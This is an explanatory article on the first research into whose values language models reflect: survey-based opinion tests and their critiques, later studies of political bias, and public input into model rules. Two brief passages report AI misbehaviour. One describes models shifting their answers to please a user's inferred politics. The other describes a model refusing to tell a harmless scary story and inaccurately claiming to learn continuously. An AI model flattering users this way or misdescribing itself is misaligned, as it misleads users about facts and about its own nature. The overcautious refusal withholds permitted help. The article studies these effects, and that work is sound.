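# Whose values do language models reflect? The first research on pluralistic alignment, 2023

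## Why did researchers start asking whose values a model has, and how can that be measured?

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to design AI systems that serve people with different values and views, instead of one average person. It took shape as a research subject in 2023, a few months after the company OpenAI released ChatGPT and the public began asking the same few language models questions. Some of those questions have no agreed answer, such as whether abortion is acceptable or whether the state should restrict guns. Any reply a model gives to them, even a refusal, is closer to some people's views than to others'. Researchers wanted to know whose views models reflected, how those views got there, and whether anyone outside the AI companies could have a say. The way developers train a model partly determines whose views it reflects.

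### From predicting text to pleasing raters

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Developers train it on a very large amount of writing, mostly from the internet, adjusting it to give high probability to the word that actually comes next. This makes it good at continuing documents, but not necessarily at answering people.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual remedy. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to build InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors first wrote good answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. Finally,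 they trained the language model on new prompts to produce answers that scored highly.

Anthropic, a rival company, replaced part of the human feedback with a written list of principles, which it called a constitution. In the method described in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a model answers a prompt designed to draw out something harmful, criticises its answer using a randomly chosen principle, and rewrites it. The researchers train the model on the rewritten answers. Then an AI, instead of a person, judges which of two answers better fits a principle, and those judgements train the reward model. The AI judges only harmlessness, and human raters still judge helpfulness.

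### What happens to the other 30

In RLHF the scores have an exact meaning. The difference between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. Suppose 100 raters compare answers A and B, and 70 prefer A. The fitted rewards then satisfy

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.70 / 0.30) ≈ 0.85

The disagreement is still recorded at this point, since anyone can convert 0.85 back into a 70 to 30 split, but it is lost in the next step. A model that only maximises reward always gives A because A scores higher, so the 30 people who wanted B never get it. The model would also give A every time if the raters had split 51 to 49.

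Real training is a little less extreme than this. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for drifting away from the starting model and set the penalty's strength at 0.02. In theory, full training under such a penalty multiplies the model's starting odds of A over B by e raised to the power of 0.85 divided by the penalty's strength. With a strength of 1 and even starting odds, the model would give A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, matching the raters. With a strength of 0.02, the multiplier is about e to the 42nd power, so the model would practically never give B.

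A stronger penalty would not fully solve the minority's problem, though. If the model picks A or B at random in the same proportions as the raters, each person gets their preferred answer only by chance. On average, 58 people in 100 would get it, compared with 70 if the model always picked A. To give all 100 the answer they prefer, the model needs some information about who is asking.

The data also usually didn't show where the raters disagreed. To save money, OpenAI had a single contractor label most comparisons. Where the researchers checked agreement, two raters agreed about 73 per cent of the time. If every comparison divided people in the same proportion, that would mean a split of roughly 84 to 16. *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) argues more generally that the standard set-up assumes a reward model of the average annotator's preference and ignores that two users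 may want different answers to the same prompt, such as a short, plain reply or a polite, thorough one.

Constitutional AI has the same bottleneck, since it also ends in one reward model, but outsiders can read its principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) counts this as an advantage over the "opaque choices" of crowdworkers, because the public can debate a list. Somebody still has to write that list, and Bai and colleagues admitted that they had chosen their own principles, about ten of them, in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research purposes. They thought a wider set of stakeholders should redo the list.

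### What researchers knew before March 2023

Researchers knew who the InstructGPT raters were because OpenAI's paper, by Ouyang and colleagues, described them in a section titled "Who are we aligning to?" The raters were about 40 contractors, most of them English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Nineteen filled in a voluntary questionnaire. Of these, about three quarters were under 35 and none was 65 or over; nearly nine in ten had a university degree; 22 per cent were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American. OpenAI had selected its raters partly for agreeing with its own researchers' rankings, and it wrote the instructions they followed. The prompts came mostly from OpenAI's early customers, whom the company had admitted from a waitlist that started with its own employees.

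In the paper, reward models trained on the choices of four fifths of the raters predicted the choices of the remaining fifth with 69.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 72.4 per cent for the raters they had learned from, so the scores did not just record a few individuals' quirks. But OpenAI had hired all of these raters, so we can learn little from the comparison about anyone else.

Early tests also found signs of a political lean. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested models on contentious questions written by other language models. According to *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), the models gave answers usually associated with the political left on subjects such as gun rights. In January 2023, *The political ideology of conversational AI* (Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte, 2023) reported that ChatGPT had a "pro-environmental,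 left-libertarian ideology", according to the abstract quoted by The Decoder. The researchers had prompted it with 630 political statements from the political compass test and two voting-advice applications (websites that match voters to parties). On Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, ChatGPT's answers came closest to the Greens, with the Social Democrats and the Left Party just behind (TUM School of Management, 2023).

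The tests were fairly crude. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) notes that Hartmann and colleagues entered their prompts by hand, allowed only four replies from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and tried each rewording once. Still, the same lean has appeared in newer models. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), which runs models through role-play conversations and scores them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal), seven of eight models averaged between 19 and 39. The exception, Grok from Elon Musk's company xAI, averaged about −8, which was not statistically different from zero. However, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a moderate overall score often conceals strong positions in opposite directions on different issues.

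None of this settles what a model's answers ought to look like. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, had offered the most developed argument on that question. Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI laboratory DeepMind, doubted that any existing moral theory captures the whole truth. Even if one did, and its discoverers knew it, they could not expect to convince everyone else, because reasonable people disagree about how to live. Building the theory into a powerful technology would therefore impose it on people who reject it. Studying what people choose does not solve the problem either, since people can be mistaken and someone must still decide whose choices count. So Gabriel proposed looking for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair.

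Gabriel explored three ways to find them. One is to look for principles that people already share for different reasons, with human rights as the leading candidate. Another is to use the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" and consider what people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or place in society. The third is to use social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual views into a collective decision. Gabriel was cautious about how much agreement already exists. A survey of 84 AI ethics codes had found that the same few words recurred, such as fairness and transparency, but with substantial disagreement about what they meant. Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little part in writing the codes.

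### Three things called pluralism

*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three positions that are easily confused in this area. Value pluralism is the philosophical view that there are several real values, which cannot be reduced to one. For example, someone deciding whether to lie to spare a friend's feelings must weigh honesty against friendship, and there may be no master value that settles the choice. Political pluralism is the view that diversity is good for a democracy and that different groups should share power. Relativism holds that no moral system is more correct than any other.

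A value pluralist can call a racist answer plainly wrong, which a relativist has trouble doing. A political pluralist can want the public to help write a model's rules while believing there is only one ultimate value. Value pluralism also applies to one person making a decision alone, so an opinion poll, which records disagreement between people, does not measure it directly. Sorensen and colleagues do not firmly side with any of the three views.

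The six projects of 2023 drew on these ideas in different mixtures:

- March: Santurkar and colleagues released OpinionQA, which compares models' answers with those of the American public.
- 25 May: OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of 100,000 dollars for experiments in letting the public decide rules for AI.
- June: Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the comparison to many countries with GlobalOpinionQA.
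- September: Sorensen and colleagues published ValuePrism, a collection of values attached to everyday situations, and Kaleido, a model trained on it.
- 17 October: Anthropic announced a model trained on principles from the public, which Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, later described in full.
- October: Jang and colleagues published Personalized Soups, which merges models trained on different preferences.

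### Giving a model an opinion poll

The earlier political tests compared a model with a position, such as "left-libertarian". Santurkar and colleagues wanted to compare it with people. Opinion polls suited this because experts have already chosen the topics and worded the questions, the answers are multiple-choice, and the pollster knows how each demographic group replied. OpinionQA takes 1,498 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. GlobalOpinionQA takes 2,556 from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey.

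The researchers give the model the question with a letter beside each answer. They then read off the probability it gives each letter as the next piece of text, rather than waiting for it to write a reply. If A, B, C and D get 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, the total is only 0.60, because the model gave the rest to other continuations. Dividing each by 0.60 gives 50, 25, 17 and 8 per cent, which is the model's opinion distribution on that question. OpinionQA leaves "refused to answer" out of the sum and compares refusals separately. The human opinion distribution is the share of people who picked each answer.

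A model's representativeness is how closely the two distributions match when researchers don't tell it whom to imitate. Its steerability is how closely its answers match those of a group, such as Democrats, when researchers first ask it to answer as a member of that group. No model can score perfectly on representativeness for every group at once, because the groups disagree with each other, but a model could in principle do so on steerability.

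What remains is to define "closeness", and here the two projects differ. OpinionQA uses

alignment = average over questions of [ 1 − W / (N − 1) ]

where N is the number of answers and W is the Wasserstein distance. Picture each distribution as piles of earth standing on the answers, one step apart. W is the least work that turns one set of piles into the other, counting the amount moved times the number of steps. The most work possible is N − 1, when everything has to travel from one end to the other, so the score runs from 0 to 1. GlobalOpinionQA uses

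similarity = average over questions of [ 1 − JSD ]

where JSD is the Jensen-Shannon distance. To compute it, average the two distributions, measure how far each lies from that average (with a standard quantity called the Kullback-Leibler divergence), take the mean of the two results, and then the square root. With base-2 logarithms it also runs from 0 to 1.

OpinionQA's score depends on the order of the answers because W counts the steps between them. Suppose everyone in a poll answers "a great deal" on a scale that continues with "a fair amount", "not too much" and "not at all". A model that puts all its probability on "a fair amount" scores 0.67, and one that puts it all on "not at all" scores 0. GlobalOpinionQA's score is 0 for both because it compares the shares answer by answer, regardless of their order. OpinionQA's score seems more sensible for a scale of agreement, but counting steps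 makes little sense when the answers have no natural order.

Now take a more divided public, and two artificial models.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | OpinionQA score | GlobalOpinionQA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | | |
| Model certain of answer 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Model that guesses evenly | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.83 | 0.80 |

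To match the public, the model that is certain of one answer has to move 30 percentage points of its probability by one step, 20 by two and 10 by three. That makes W = 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1, so its score is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. The model that guesses evenly has to move 15 points by three steps and 5 points by one, so W = 0.5 and its score is 1 − 0.5/3, or about 0.83. The Jensen-Shannon distance from the public is about 0.63 for the certain model and 0.20 for the even guesser.

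The even guesser scores better on both measures, although its answers carry no information about what anyone thinks. A high score may therefore show only that a model spreads its probability across the answers, not that it reflects a population's views. The certain model scores worse even though it picks the most popular answer, so a low score may only show that a model is too certain. Models trained hard on a single reward tend towards that kind of certainty. A model's score is hard to interpret without a random guesser for comparison, and Santurkar and colleagues included one among their baselines.

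## What did the survey tests find, and how far can they be trusted?

OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA both found that models' answers matched some people's answers much better than others'. Later researchers showed that part of this pattern comes from the multiple-choice format, but probably not all of it.

### Whom OpenAI's models resembled

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the models' survey answers with those of the American public and of 60 groups within it, such as Republicans, Catholics and people aged 65 or over. Every group's answers were closer to those of the public as a whole than any model's were. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats match Republicans on climate change.

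Four of the nine were base models, and the other five had further training on human feedback. OpenAI's newest model, text-davinci-003, had this further training but matched the public less well than the base model davinci. The table gives representativeness scores for three of OpenAI's models, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Group | ada (base) | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (feedback-trained) |
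|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base models were closest to moderates and people on low incomes, while text-davinci-003 was closest to liberals, high earners and the well educated. However, this shift is only relative, because text-davinci-003 matched liberals less well than davinci did (0.721 against 0.774). It looks liberal because its match with very conservative people fell about twice as much.

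The groups that OpenAI's feedback-trained models matched best resemble the InstructGPT raters, who were mostly young graduates. All nine models poorly matched people aged 65 or over, an age group absent from OpenAI's survey of those raters. These patterns only suggest that raters influenced the models, because OpenAI has not published who rated answers for its commercial models. AI21's feedback-trained model kept roughly the same profile as the base models, so feedback does not always produce a liberal lean.

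### Collapse to the most common view

text-davinci-003 scored badly partly because it was so certain. It typically put more than 99 per cent of its probability on one answer, including on whether it approved of Joe Biden. People disagree more than that, even within one party.

To find out whose answer text-davinci-003 was picking, Santurkar and colleagues took each political group's real answers and exaggerated them until almost all the weight lay on the group's most common answer. The model's answers were close to these exaggerated versions for liberals and moderates. It gave the typical liberal answer as if every liberal agreed with it. If the researchers had recorded only each group's most common answer, they would have concluded that the model represented Democrats very well.

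The researchers then tested whether they could steer the models to answer as a member of one of 22 groups, using 500 questions on which groups often disagree. They prompted the models with an earlier survey answer that revealed the group, a short self-description, or an instruction to pretend to belong to it. For each question they counted only the prompt that worked best, which should overstate how well steering works. Most models matched the groups better after steering, but the improvement was similar for every group, so those a model had matched badly before were still matched less well than the others.

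The models were also inconsistent across topics. Santurkar and colleagues measured how often the group a model matched best on one topic was also the group it matched best overall. The figure ranged from 39 to 62 per cent. Even text-davinci-003, which was closest to liberals overall, was closer to conservatives on religion.

The researchers called OpinionQA "a probe rather than a benchmark" and warned developers not to train models to score highly on it. A model that matched public opinion perfectly would also reproduce the public's racist views, and one that could imitate any group perfectly might tell people only what they already believe.

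### One model and many countries

Durmus and colleagues put the GlobalOpinionQA questions to a single Anthropic model, trained with both RLHF and Constitutional AI. With the pollsters' original wording, its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. This is not very surprising, because the model had learned mostly from English text and from North American raters. Its constitution included a few principles encouraging it to consider non-Western perspectives, but these do not seem to have been enough.

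This model was overconfident too. One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 per cent, but 41.2 per cent of Americans, 48.67 per cent of Turks and 83.08 per cent of Russians chose it. On this question the model was far even from the Americans, who were among the people it resembled most.

Next, the researchers asked the model how someone from a particular country would respond. On average, its answers moved closest to those of the country named, but the individual answers were less encouraging. On one question, mentioning Russia replaced an American-looking answer with a stereotype of Russians. About 31 per cent of both Russians and Americans told pollsters that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. With no country mentioned, the model put 0.8 per cent on that answer and mostly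 chose "depends on the situation". When the question mentioned Russia, the figure rose to 73.9 per cent, and the model's explanation was that Russians hold traditional family values and follow Orthodox Christian morality. It put only 0.5 per cent on "morally acceptable", which 42.1 per cent of Russians had chosen.

Finally, they asked the questions in Russian, Chinese and Turkish. This did not bring the model's answers closer to those of people who speak these languages. One question was whether the government should be able to stop people from calling for violent protests. Asked in Turkish, the model defended free speech, whereas 57 per cent of Turks said the government should have that power. When the researchers asked in English how a Turk would answer, the model gave the Turkish majority's view. It had apparently learned something about Turkish opinion, but asking in Turkish wasn't enough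 to make it answer that way.

Durmus and colleagues also varied the amount of RLHF and, to their surprise, found no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. This seems to conflict with OpinionQA, but OpinionQA compared separate commercial models that may have differed in other ways, while Anthropic changed the amount of feedback for its own model. Anthropic's raters roughly matched the American census, and the InstructGPT raters did not. The choice of raters may matter more than the amount of feedback, but neither project tested this. GlobalOpinionQA also compared whole countries, so it could have missed a shift from resembling conservative Americans to resembling liberal ones.

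### Could the models just be guessing?

In June 2023, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner argued in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* that many of these results had a much more mundane explanation. They used 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. The current version of their paper covers 43 models.

The survey asks for plain facts, such as a person's sex or whether they gave birth in the past year. Americans split almost evenly on the first question, and nearly all answer "no" to the second. A model that reflected the population should therefore divide its probability almost evenly on the first and put nearly all of it on "no" for the second. The base models spread their probability about equally widely on both. These models, especially the smaller ones, also tended to favour whichever answer was labelled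 A.

The researchers put the answers in many different orders and averaged the results to remove the effect of the letters labeling them. The base models then chose each answer almost equally often, as if they were guessing at random. Models with further training varied more from question to question, but their answers were still closer to random guessing than to those of the American population. GPT-4 came closest to real people, but its answers were closer to the census than to random guessing on only 6 of the 25 questions.

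A model that chooses every answer equally often will seem to resemble whichever group is most evenly divided. Suppose low earners split 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent over four answers, and high earners split 60, 20, 10 and 10. On OpinionQA's measure, the model scores 0.93 for low earners and 0.73 for high earners. In the actual Pew data, the most evenly divided groups by income, ideology and religion are low earners, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics, and OpinionQA's base models matched these groups best. Older and widowed people are among the least evenly divided, and all the models matched them badly.

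Guessing evenly among the answer options would also explain an odd result in OpinionQA. The smallest base model, ada, had the highest score of all nine models for every ideological and income group. This was probably because its answers were more spread out, not because it had learned the most about American opinion.

Santurkar and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism. They repeated their analysis with the answers shuffled, and again with extra instructions or a worked example before the question. The scores changed slightly, but the ranking of the models and the groups they matched best stayed largely the same. This is a reasonable response to the concern that models favor certain answer letters, though the team tried only one random order per question instead of averaging over many. It doesn't address the concern about guessing, because a model that picked each answer equally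 often would get the same score in any order.

Guessing cannot explain text-davinci-003's results, however, because the model nearly always gave one answer almost all the probability. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggested that its liberal shift might come from a preference for certain letters or positions. But when Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the answer options, the model still matched agnostics (0.706) better than Protestants (0.675), and the gap was slightly wider than without shuffling. So OpinionQA tells us little about whose opinions base models reflect, but its finding about text-davinci-003 is more reliable.

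### Do the answers survive a change of format?

Few people ask a chatbot multiple-choice questions, so it matters whether the answers carry over to ordinary use. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* tested this with ten models and the 62 statements of the political compass test. Without an instruction to pick one of the four options, four of the models never did, and one more did so only once. The model that picked an option most often did so only about three times in four. In a sample of 100 replies that didn't pick an option, 63 argued both sides and only 6 refused outright. Most earlier studies had required a choice, so they measured answers that users would rarely see.

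Small changes in wording also changed the answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", and disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten such rewordings, it contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements. Its overall position moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test, though it always stayed in the left-libertarian quarter.

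The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 and a smaller model, Mistral 7B, to write something longer, such as a blog post that took a clear stance. On about a third of the statements, the models reversed their usual multiple-choice answer, always from agreeing to disagreeing. About two thirds of the reversals on economic questions were to the right. The researchers concluded that claims about a model's opinions should be "local", meaning limited to the setting of the test.

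Comparisons between countries are at least as fragile. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave 180 of the GlobalOpinionQA questions to five leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's text instead of its number. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

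They also told the models to answer as people from 15 countries would. With an ordinary prompt, the average distance between a model and a human population was about six times the distance between two human populations. With a prompt they had optimised by computer, it was about twice that distance. This result and that of Durmus and colleagues could both be true, although they seem to conflict. When a model answers as a Russian, its answers can be closer to Russia's than to any other country's and still be further from Russia's than France's are.

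Khan and colleagues give an example of how much a question's format can affect the answer. An earlier study had reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues got a similar result when they made the model choose between countries, but when they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

### Do newer models still lean the same way?

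It is unclear whether the national skew persists. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that when models answered for different countries, their scores on six cultural dimensions clustered near the middle of the scale and differed markedly from the countries' actual scores. This suggests that models still understate the differences between countries, but it isn't evidence that they are still closest to the United States and Europe.

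The evidence on politics is much better, at least for multiple-choice questions. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) used the same Pew polls and distance measure as OpinionQA to test six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model was closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57 to 63 per cent of all questions and on 75 to 82 per cent of the most partisan ones.

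The order of the answers still matters. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the order moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. But order doesn't seem to explain the models' political lean. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) rearranges the options so that a model that ignores their content ends up near the centre of the political compass, and the larger models still mostly landed in the left-libertarian quadrant.

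However, the lean depends heavily on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel took the 500 most partisan questions and added one sentence in which the user claimed to be a conservative Republican. The share of questions on which the models were closer to Democrats fell from 70–77 per cent to 14–43 per cent. When the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat instead, the share rose only to 85–93 per cent.

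Törnberg and Schimmel think that models fit their answers to what the user probably wants, and that they treat a bare survey question as coming from a left-leaning academic. When the researchers asked which answer the user wanted, the models named the Democratic one 75 per cent of the time, even when the user had revealed nothing. This probably explains part of the leftward lean. But when users said they were a retiree or an ordinary American, the answers moved only slightly to the right. If the models leaned left mainly to please academics, one would expect a larger shift.

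The results also depend on the kind of question. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, compared models' answers to a Swiss political questionnaire with their votes on real Swiss referendums. The models agreed most with the left on the questionnaire, but on the referendums they were closest to two parties nearer the centre. Two of the models voted "no" on 83 to 94 per cent of the referendums, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative, which looks more like caution about change than a left-wing view. Some models' answers also changed with the language of the question. Mistral's model was consistent across languages only half the time, compared with 98 per cent of the time for GPT-5.4.

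The evidence on open-ended answers is mixed. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) gave one model the beginnings of 84 sentences on political subjects and let it complete them freely. The model responded to all of them with a balanced list of perspectives, which suggests that the left lean in other studies may come from forcing models to choose an answer. *PoliticsBench*, however, found a left lean in role-play that barely changed as the conversations went on.

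A text can also look balanced to a researcher and still please one side more than the other. So Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 Americans to rate answers to political questions adapted from Reddit posts. The raters did not know which model had written each answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT 5.4's ordinary answers got an average approval of 0.72 from people on the liberal side of an issue and 0.60 from people on the conservative side. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama Maverick had smaller gaps in the same direction, and Grok 4.1 was almost even, at 0.61 and 0.60. The pattern varied by issue, and on school vouchers, for example, conservatives liked most of the models' answers better than liberals did.

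An answer can please liberals through its tone or choice of facts without taking their side, so their approval doesn't necessarily mean the answer agrees with them. The gap doesn't simply come from conservatives disliking AI, because when Stray and colleagues told GPT 5.4 to write one short paragraph for each side, liberals rated the result 0.69 and conservatives 0.68.

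## Can the public write the rules for a model?

Even an accurate survey of whose opinions a model reflects does not give people a say in how it behaves. In 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic both asked the public for rules. Anthropic also trained a model on the rules it collected, but neither company let the public make the final decision.

### OpenAI's ten experiments

OpenAI offered its Democratic Inputs to AI grants for processes in which a broadly representative group of people would deliberate and reach a decision openly. Each team had to try its process with at least 500 people and publish its code. OpenAI suggested questions such as when an assistant may give medical advice and how far it should adapt to a user's tastes. The results would not bind the company, which cared more about finding good methods than about the answers.

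OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. The ten winning teams used different methods. Inclusive.AI gave people voting tokens to spread over many statements, so they could show how strongly they felt about each. Generative Social Choice looked for a few positions that together covered the range of opinion, rather than one position for everyone.

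*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes three attempts, all with Americans, to write guidelines that opposing groups would support. Each began with an online discussion among 250 or 300 people, who learned about the issue, answered questions in their own words and voted on one another's answers. Nobody could vote on hundreds of answers, so a machine-learning model estimated the missing votes. The researchers then scored each answer by its support in the demographic group that liked it least. An answer that 90 per cent of Democrats and 55 per cent of Republicans agreed with would score no more than 55.

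GPT-4 turned the best answers into 30 to 40 possible rules and estimated how well an answer justified each one. The researchers multiplied that estimate by the answer's score. A rule about linking to reputable medical sources, for instance, got 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. They picked 7 to 15 rules from the ranked list and revised them with experts, then with a second public group. A third group of 1,000 people voted on the revised rules. A run took about two weeks and cost around $10,000, while a citizens' assembly can take months and cost hundreds of thousands.

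| Guidelines on | Overall support | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75% | 78% | 72% | 74% |
| Wars and conflicts | 81% | 85% | 79% | 77% |
| Vaccines | 78% | 87% | 76% | 72% |

Konya and colleagues chose vaccines as a hard test because the subject divides Americans politically, and 72 per cent support among Republicans is impressive. However, people were approving or rejecting one finished document, not choosing between it and an alternative, such as rules written by a company. Some good advice was also less popular. Doctors suggested ranking medical sources by how much the AI should trust them, with medical societies' guidelines at the top and individual doctors' opinions at the bottom. The team added this to the AI's medical guidelines, where it got 64 per cent support, the second-lowest of the 11 clauses.

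Many of the ten teams found that public opinion changed often, even from day to day, so it is unclear how long a result stays valid. Some found that people recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI, and that optimists tended to approve of whatever AI models did. Konya and colleagues' participants were also keener on AI than the general public, so the study's support figures may be somewhat too high.

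The majority also overruled small groups with strong views. In every Collective Dialogues session, a few people thought it was always wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions. Scoring answers by their support in the least supportive group didn't protect these people, because the groups were defined by traits such as age, religion and party, not by opinions about AI.

### From 1,127 suggestions to 75 principles

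Anthropic partnered with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) on Collective Constitutional AI. Earlier in 2023, CIP had created "Alignment Assemblies" to work out how public input could shape AI.

The two organisations recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They accepted only people who had recently talked about generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it, because pilot studies without this filter had produced a lot of nonsense. Huang and colleagues thought the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But hearing of ChatGPT is a much weaker requirement than discussing generative AI and reading about it, so the participants were probably more interested in AI than most Americans.

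Participants used a website called Polis, where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples. Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. CIP removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant, duplicated or impossible to train into a model, which left 275.

Polis then placed the participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who had voted alike close together, and a clustering algorithm divided them into two opinion groups. The paper's figure shows groups of 708 and 386 people, a total of 1,094 instead of 1,002. Huang and colleagues' blog post announcing the project says that its version of the figure uses data from before they removed invalid participants. That probably accounts for the extra 92.

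To choose among the statements, the researchers used group-aware consensus. A statement's score is the estimated share of the first group that agrees with it, multiplied by the estimated share of the second:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Suppose 95 per cent of the 708 people and 50 per cent of the 386 agree with a statement. That is about 866 people out of 1,094, or 79 per cent, enough to win almost any ordinary vote. But the statement's group-aware consensus is only 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475, below the cut-off of 0.723, so the researchers would drop it. The size of the groups doesn't affect the score, so the smaller group can block a rule that the larger one strongly supports. A statement with equal support in both groups needed slightly more than 85 per cent in each to pass.

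Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution and took the 95 highest-scoring public statements, which put the cut-off at 0.723. They matched the number because they worried that training might fail on a very different document. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for comparing two answers. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The final list had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's.

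### What the public's rules changed

The researchers trained one small model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the data, the number of training steps and the random seeds. Any difference between the models should therefore come from the constitutions.

About half of the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity, on presenting all sides and on being accessible to people with disabilities. It also described what a model should do more often than Anthropic's version, which tended to list what a model should avoid.

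| Test | Model with public constitution | Model with Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Elo scores come from people comparing two models' answers, much as chess ratings come from games. On the usual scale, a lead of 22 points means winning about 53 comparisons in 100, a difference users would hardly notice. The paper calls the harmlessness gap "only just statistically significant", while the earlier blog post reported no significant differences.

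The clearest difference was on BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. The public model was less biased on all nine dimensions tested, with an especially large improvement on disability. The researchers suggest the principle about accessibility may explain this. Another possible reason is that the public model was more likely to answer "I don't know", which is the right response to many of these questions.

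The two models also handled some conversations differently. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model said no and explained the evidence, while the other said it had no view on "controversial claims". The public model refused to tell a scary story, apparently because one of its principles was to choose the response that is "least scary". Asked whether it could learn new things, it answered "Absolutely!" and described itself as continuously improving. The other model replied, more accurately, that its knowledge was fixed by its training. One public principle favoured responses that show "learning from mistakes and improvement", and it seems to have outweighed several others that favoured truthful ones. Huang and colleagues had left the model to resolve such conflicts.

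### Following people's rules without sharing their opinions

Although Americans wrote its rules, the public model matched Americans' answers to the opinion polls in OpinionQA less well than the model with Anthropic's constitution did. The gap was 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers believe this is because the public model more often refused to give an opinion.

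If so, the model was doing what people had asked. Participants had voted for rules about being impartial and sticking to facts over opinion. A model that follows those rules will often decline to say whether it approves of a president, a question most Americans would answer, and this lowers its representativeness score.

People can want an assistant that doesn't share their views, just as they can want a judge who doesn't. A model's score on OpinionQA therefore doesn't show whether it respects the public's wishes. To find out what people want from a model, researchers have to ask them how it should behave, not what they think about abortion or gun control.

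### How much of it was the public's doing?

The researchers, rather than the public, made many of the choices. CIP alone decided which statements to remove, and some of its decisions were debatable, such as rejecting a proposal to keep people with criminal records from using AI. Huang and colleagues reply that they set the criteria in advance, had several people merge the statements independently, and published the data so that others could check their work. These steps make the choices easier to criticise but still leave them to the researchers.

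The example statements may have affected the outcome more than the researchers thought. At least nine of the 21 ended up in the public constitution, nearly word for word or merged with similar suggestions. The researchers had considered a material effect unlikely because only the first few voters were especially likely to see the examples. Five of the nine were inspired by Anthropic's own constitution, so they must account for some of the overlap between the two documents. But participants voted for these statements, and would probably have written some of them anyway, since several people independently proposed rules against racism and causing harm.

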